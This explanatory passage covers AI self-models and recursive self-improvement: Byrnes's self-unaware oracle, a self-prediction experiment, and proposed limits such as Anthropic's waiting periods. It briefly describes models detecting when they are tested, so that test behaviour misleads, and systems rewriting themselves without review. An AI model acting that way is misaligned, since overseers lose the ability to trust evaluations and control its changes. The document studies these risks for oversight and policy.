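Byrnes recognised two main drawbacks. The design seems incompatible with reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns from rewards has to represent its own actions. Giving up reinforcement learning would matter more now than in 2019, because it has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. The oracle would also need a person to carry out its suggestions. Byrnes expected that an agent built the same way would immediately start modelling itself.

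The oracle's answers could also be dangerous without any intent to deceive. A scenario might describe a drug that cures cancer but leave out that it also causes a plague. Byrnes proposes asking follow-up questions about the drug's effects, but users would have to think of the right ones.

A kind of self-model could also return through the news. If the oracle found a cure for cancer, newspapers might report that an AI in Mexico had found it. When the oracle was next asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that the same AI would find the cure, and try to work out what that AI would say. Byrnes suggests avoiding this by asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

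### Why the design may not work

In the comments on the essay, one critic agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but doubted that anyone could build one. If a system affects the world, accounting for those effects can improve its predictions, so training for accurate prediction could produce a self-model. The critic saw no way to tell in advance whether it would. Byrnes agreed that one of the essay's three main examples was less clear than it had first seemed.

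Another commenter thought that removing all information about the system's own effects from its data would be enough, though perhaps not strictly necessary, and expected this to be very hard. The commenter had worked for an advertising-data company that removed personal details from its records to meet a legal standard and later found that it could still narrow each record down to about three people. Byrnes replied that the plan was to keep facts about the system's internal operations out of its world model, which is a problem of software design and doesn't require filtering the data.

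Later experiments give the doubters some support. Language models such as Gemma developed a limited ability to detect changes in their own activations without being trained to introspect. A developer who wanted a model without self-knowledge would have to prevent such abilities from developing, or find and remove them.

Removing self-knowledge might also achieve less than Byrnes hoped. One commenter pointed out that evolution has no awareness of itself but still tends to spread and to produce organisms that evolve more efficiently. A process without a self-model can therefore act in ways that resemble self-preservation.

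### Could a self-model make an AI safer?

Self-modelling might have the opposite effect and make an AI easier to supervise. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to do a task and predict some of their own activations at the same time. The training aimed to minimise

total error = w₁ × task error + w₂ × self-prediction error

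where w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each part. A network can reduce its self-prediction error by making better predictions or by making its activations easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected the second effect to make the networks simpler.

They tested this on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews. For a fair comparison, they removed the self-prediction outputs after training, then measured each network's complexity. They measured how widely the weights in the final layer were spread, since a network with many weights near zero makes little use of some of its inputs. They also estimated how many parameters the network effectively uses. Both measures fell in all three tasks, and generally fell further when self-prediction counted for more in training.

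The networks did not become more accurate. Most did about as well as before on the digits, but the smallest ones failed to learn the task properly when self-prediction had too much weight. A network whose activations never changed would be perfectly predictable but useless at recognising digits.

Premakumar and colleagues suggest that networks which are easier for themselves to predict may also be easier for others to predict, which could help with cooperation. They didn't test whether people or other networks could predict these networks better. The self-models were also far simpler than one that could predict how an agent will behave after it rewrites its tools. In the digit experiments, the final layer predicted the activations of the layer that fed directly into it, so it could make much of this prediction by copying its input.

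Overseers could benefit more directly if an AI had an accurate self-model and reported honestly on it. The imaginary invoice agent could warn its users that it often misreads German figures. An agent whose notes had made it too generous with refunds could notice the change and ask someone to review them. Current self-reports are too unreliable to replace tests, but overseers could still use them to decide what to check. But self-knowledge may also help a model detect when people are testing it, which would make its behaviour in tests a poorer guide to what it does elsewhere.

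The danger of a self-model depends on what the system can do with it. A system that reports a weakness and waits for people to fix it carries less risk than one that uses the same information to rewrite itself without review. Training can produce a self-model that nobody intended, so limiting a system's access to code, computers and accounts looks more practical than trying to prevent it from having one.

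### When should limits apply?

In an AI laboratory, many people and systems contribute to improvements, so a safeguard that controls only one program's edits would miss much of the process. Limiting the whole process requires some way to tell when ordinary use of AI tools has become something more dangerous.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, says there is no consensus on what should trigger closer monitoring of recursive self-improvement or a pause in development. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify these thresholds, and the institute also plans to develop ways to monitor systems that can modify their own behaviour and to decide when to escalate concerns. It expects recursive self-improvement to emerge gradually, through advances in models, tools and the connections between agents, which makes it hard to draw a line at any one advance. In *Drawing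 the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the institute's Krystal Jackson discusses how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches the threshold if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustain that pace for several months.

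*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this threshold is too permissive and that nobody could measure it, since the framework doesn't define "several months" or a "generational" improvement. Waiting several months matters because a laboratory that takes four weeks per generation could build three generations in three months before meeting the second test. The paper proposes instead that development halt when an independent body finds that AI can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person two months.

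### Waiting before using a new model

A waiting period avoids the need to identify exactly when self-improvement becomes dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as part of an outline for legislation. The outline also includes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in AI companies. The proposal is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

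Under the proposed law, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models during the new model's first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could later lengthen that period. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

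The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the period over time. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay, which allowed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems.

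A waiting period sets a minimum length for each cycle of self-improvement, so the cycles can't keep getting shorter, as the doublings did in the explosive version of the simple growth model. If every model has to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, at most 26 cycles fit into a year. With a 90-day wait, at most four fit. But the wait doesn't limit how much a system can gain in each cycle, and researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

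The effect of a waiting period also depends on what counts as a new model. If a laboratory improves a model in many small steps, each step might be too small to start another one. A better scaffold around an older model might not count at all, even though changing only the scaffold raised Opus 4.5's Terminal Bench score by ten percentage points.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that the waiting periods continue throughout a rapid rise in AI capabilities. The estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

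| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges. Under the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

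Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If people lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude, six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do.

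Amodei rejects a complete stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes that careful choices can make the risks very small. Lifland argues that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower development, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a long enough slowdown would probably require an international agreement.
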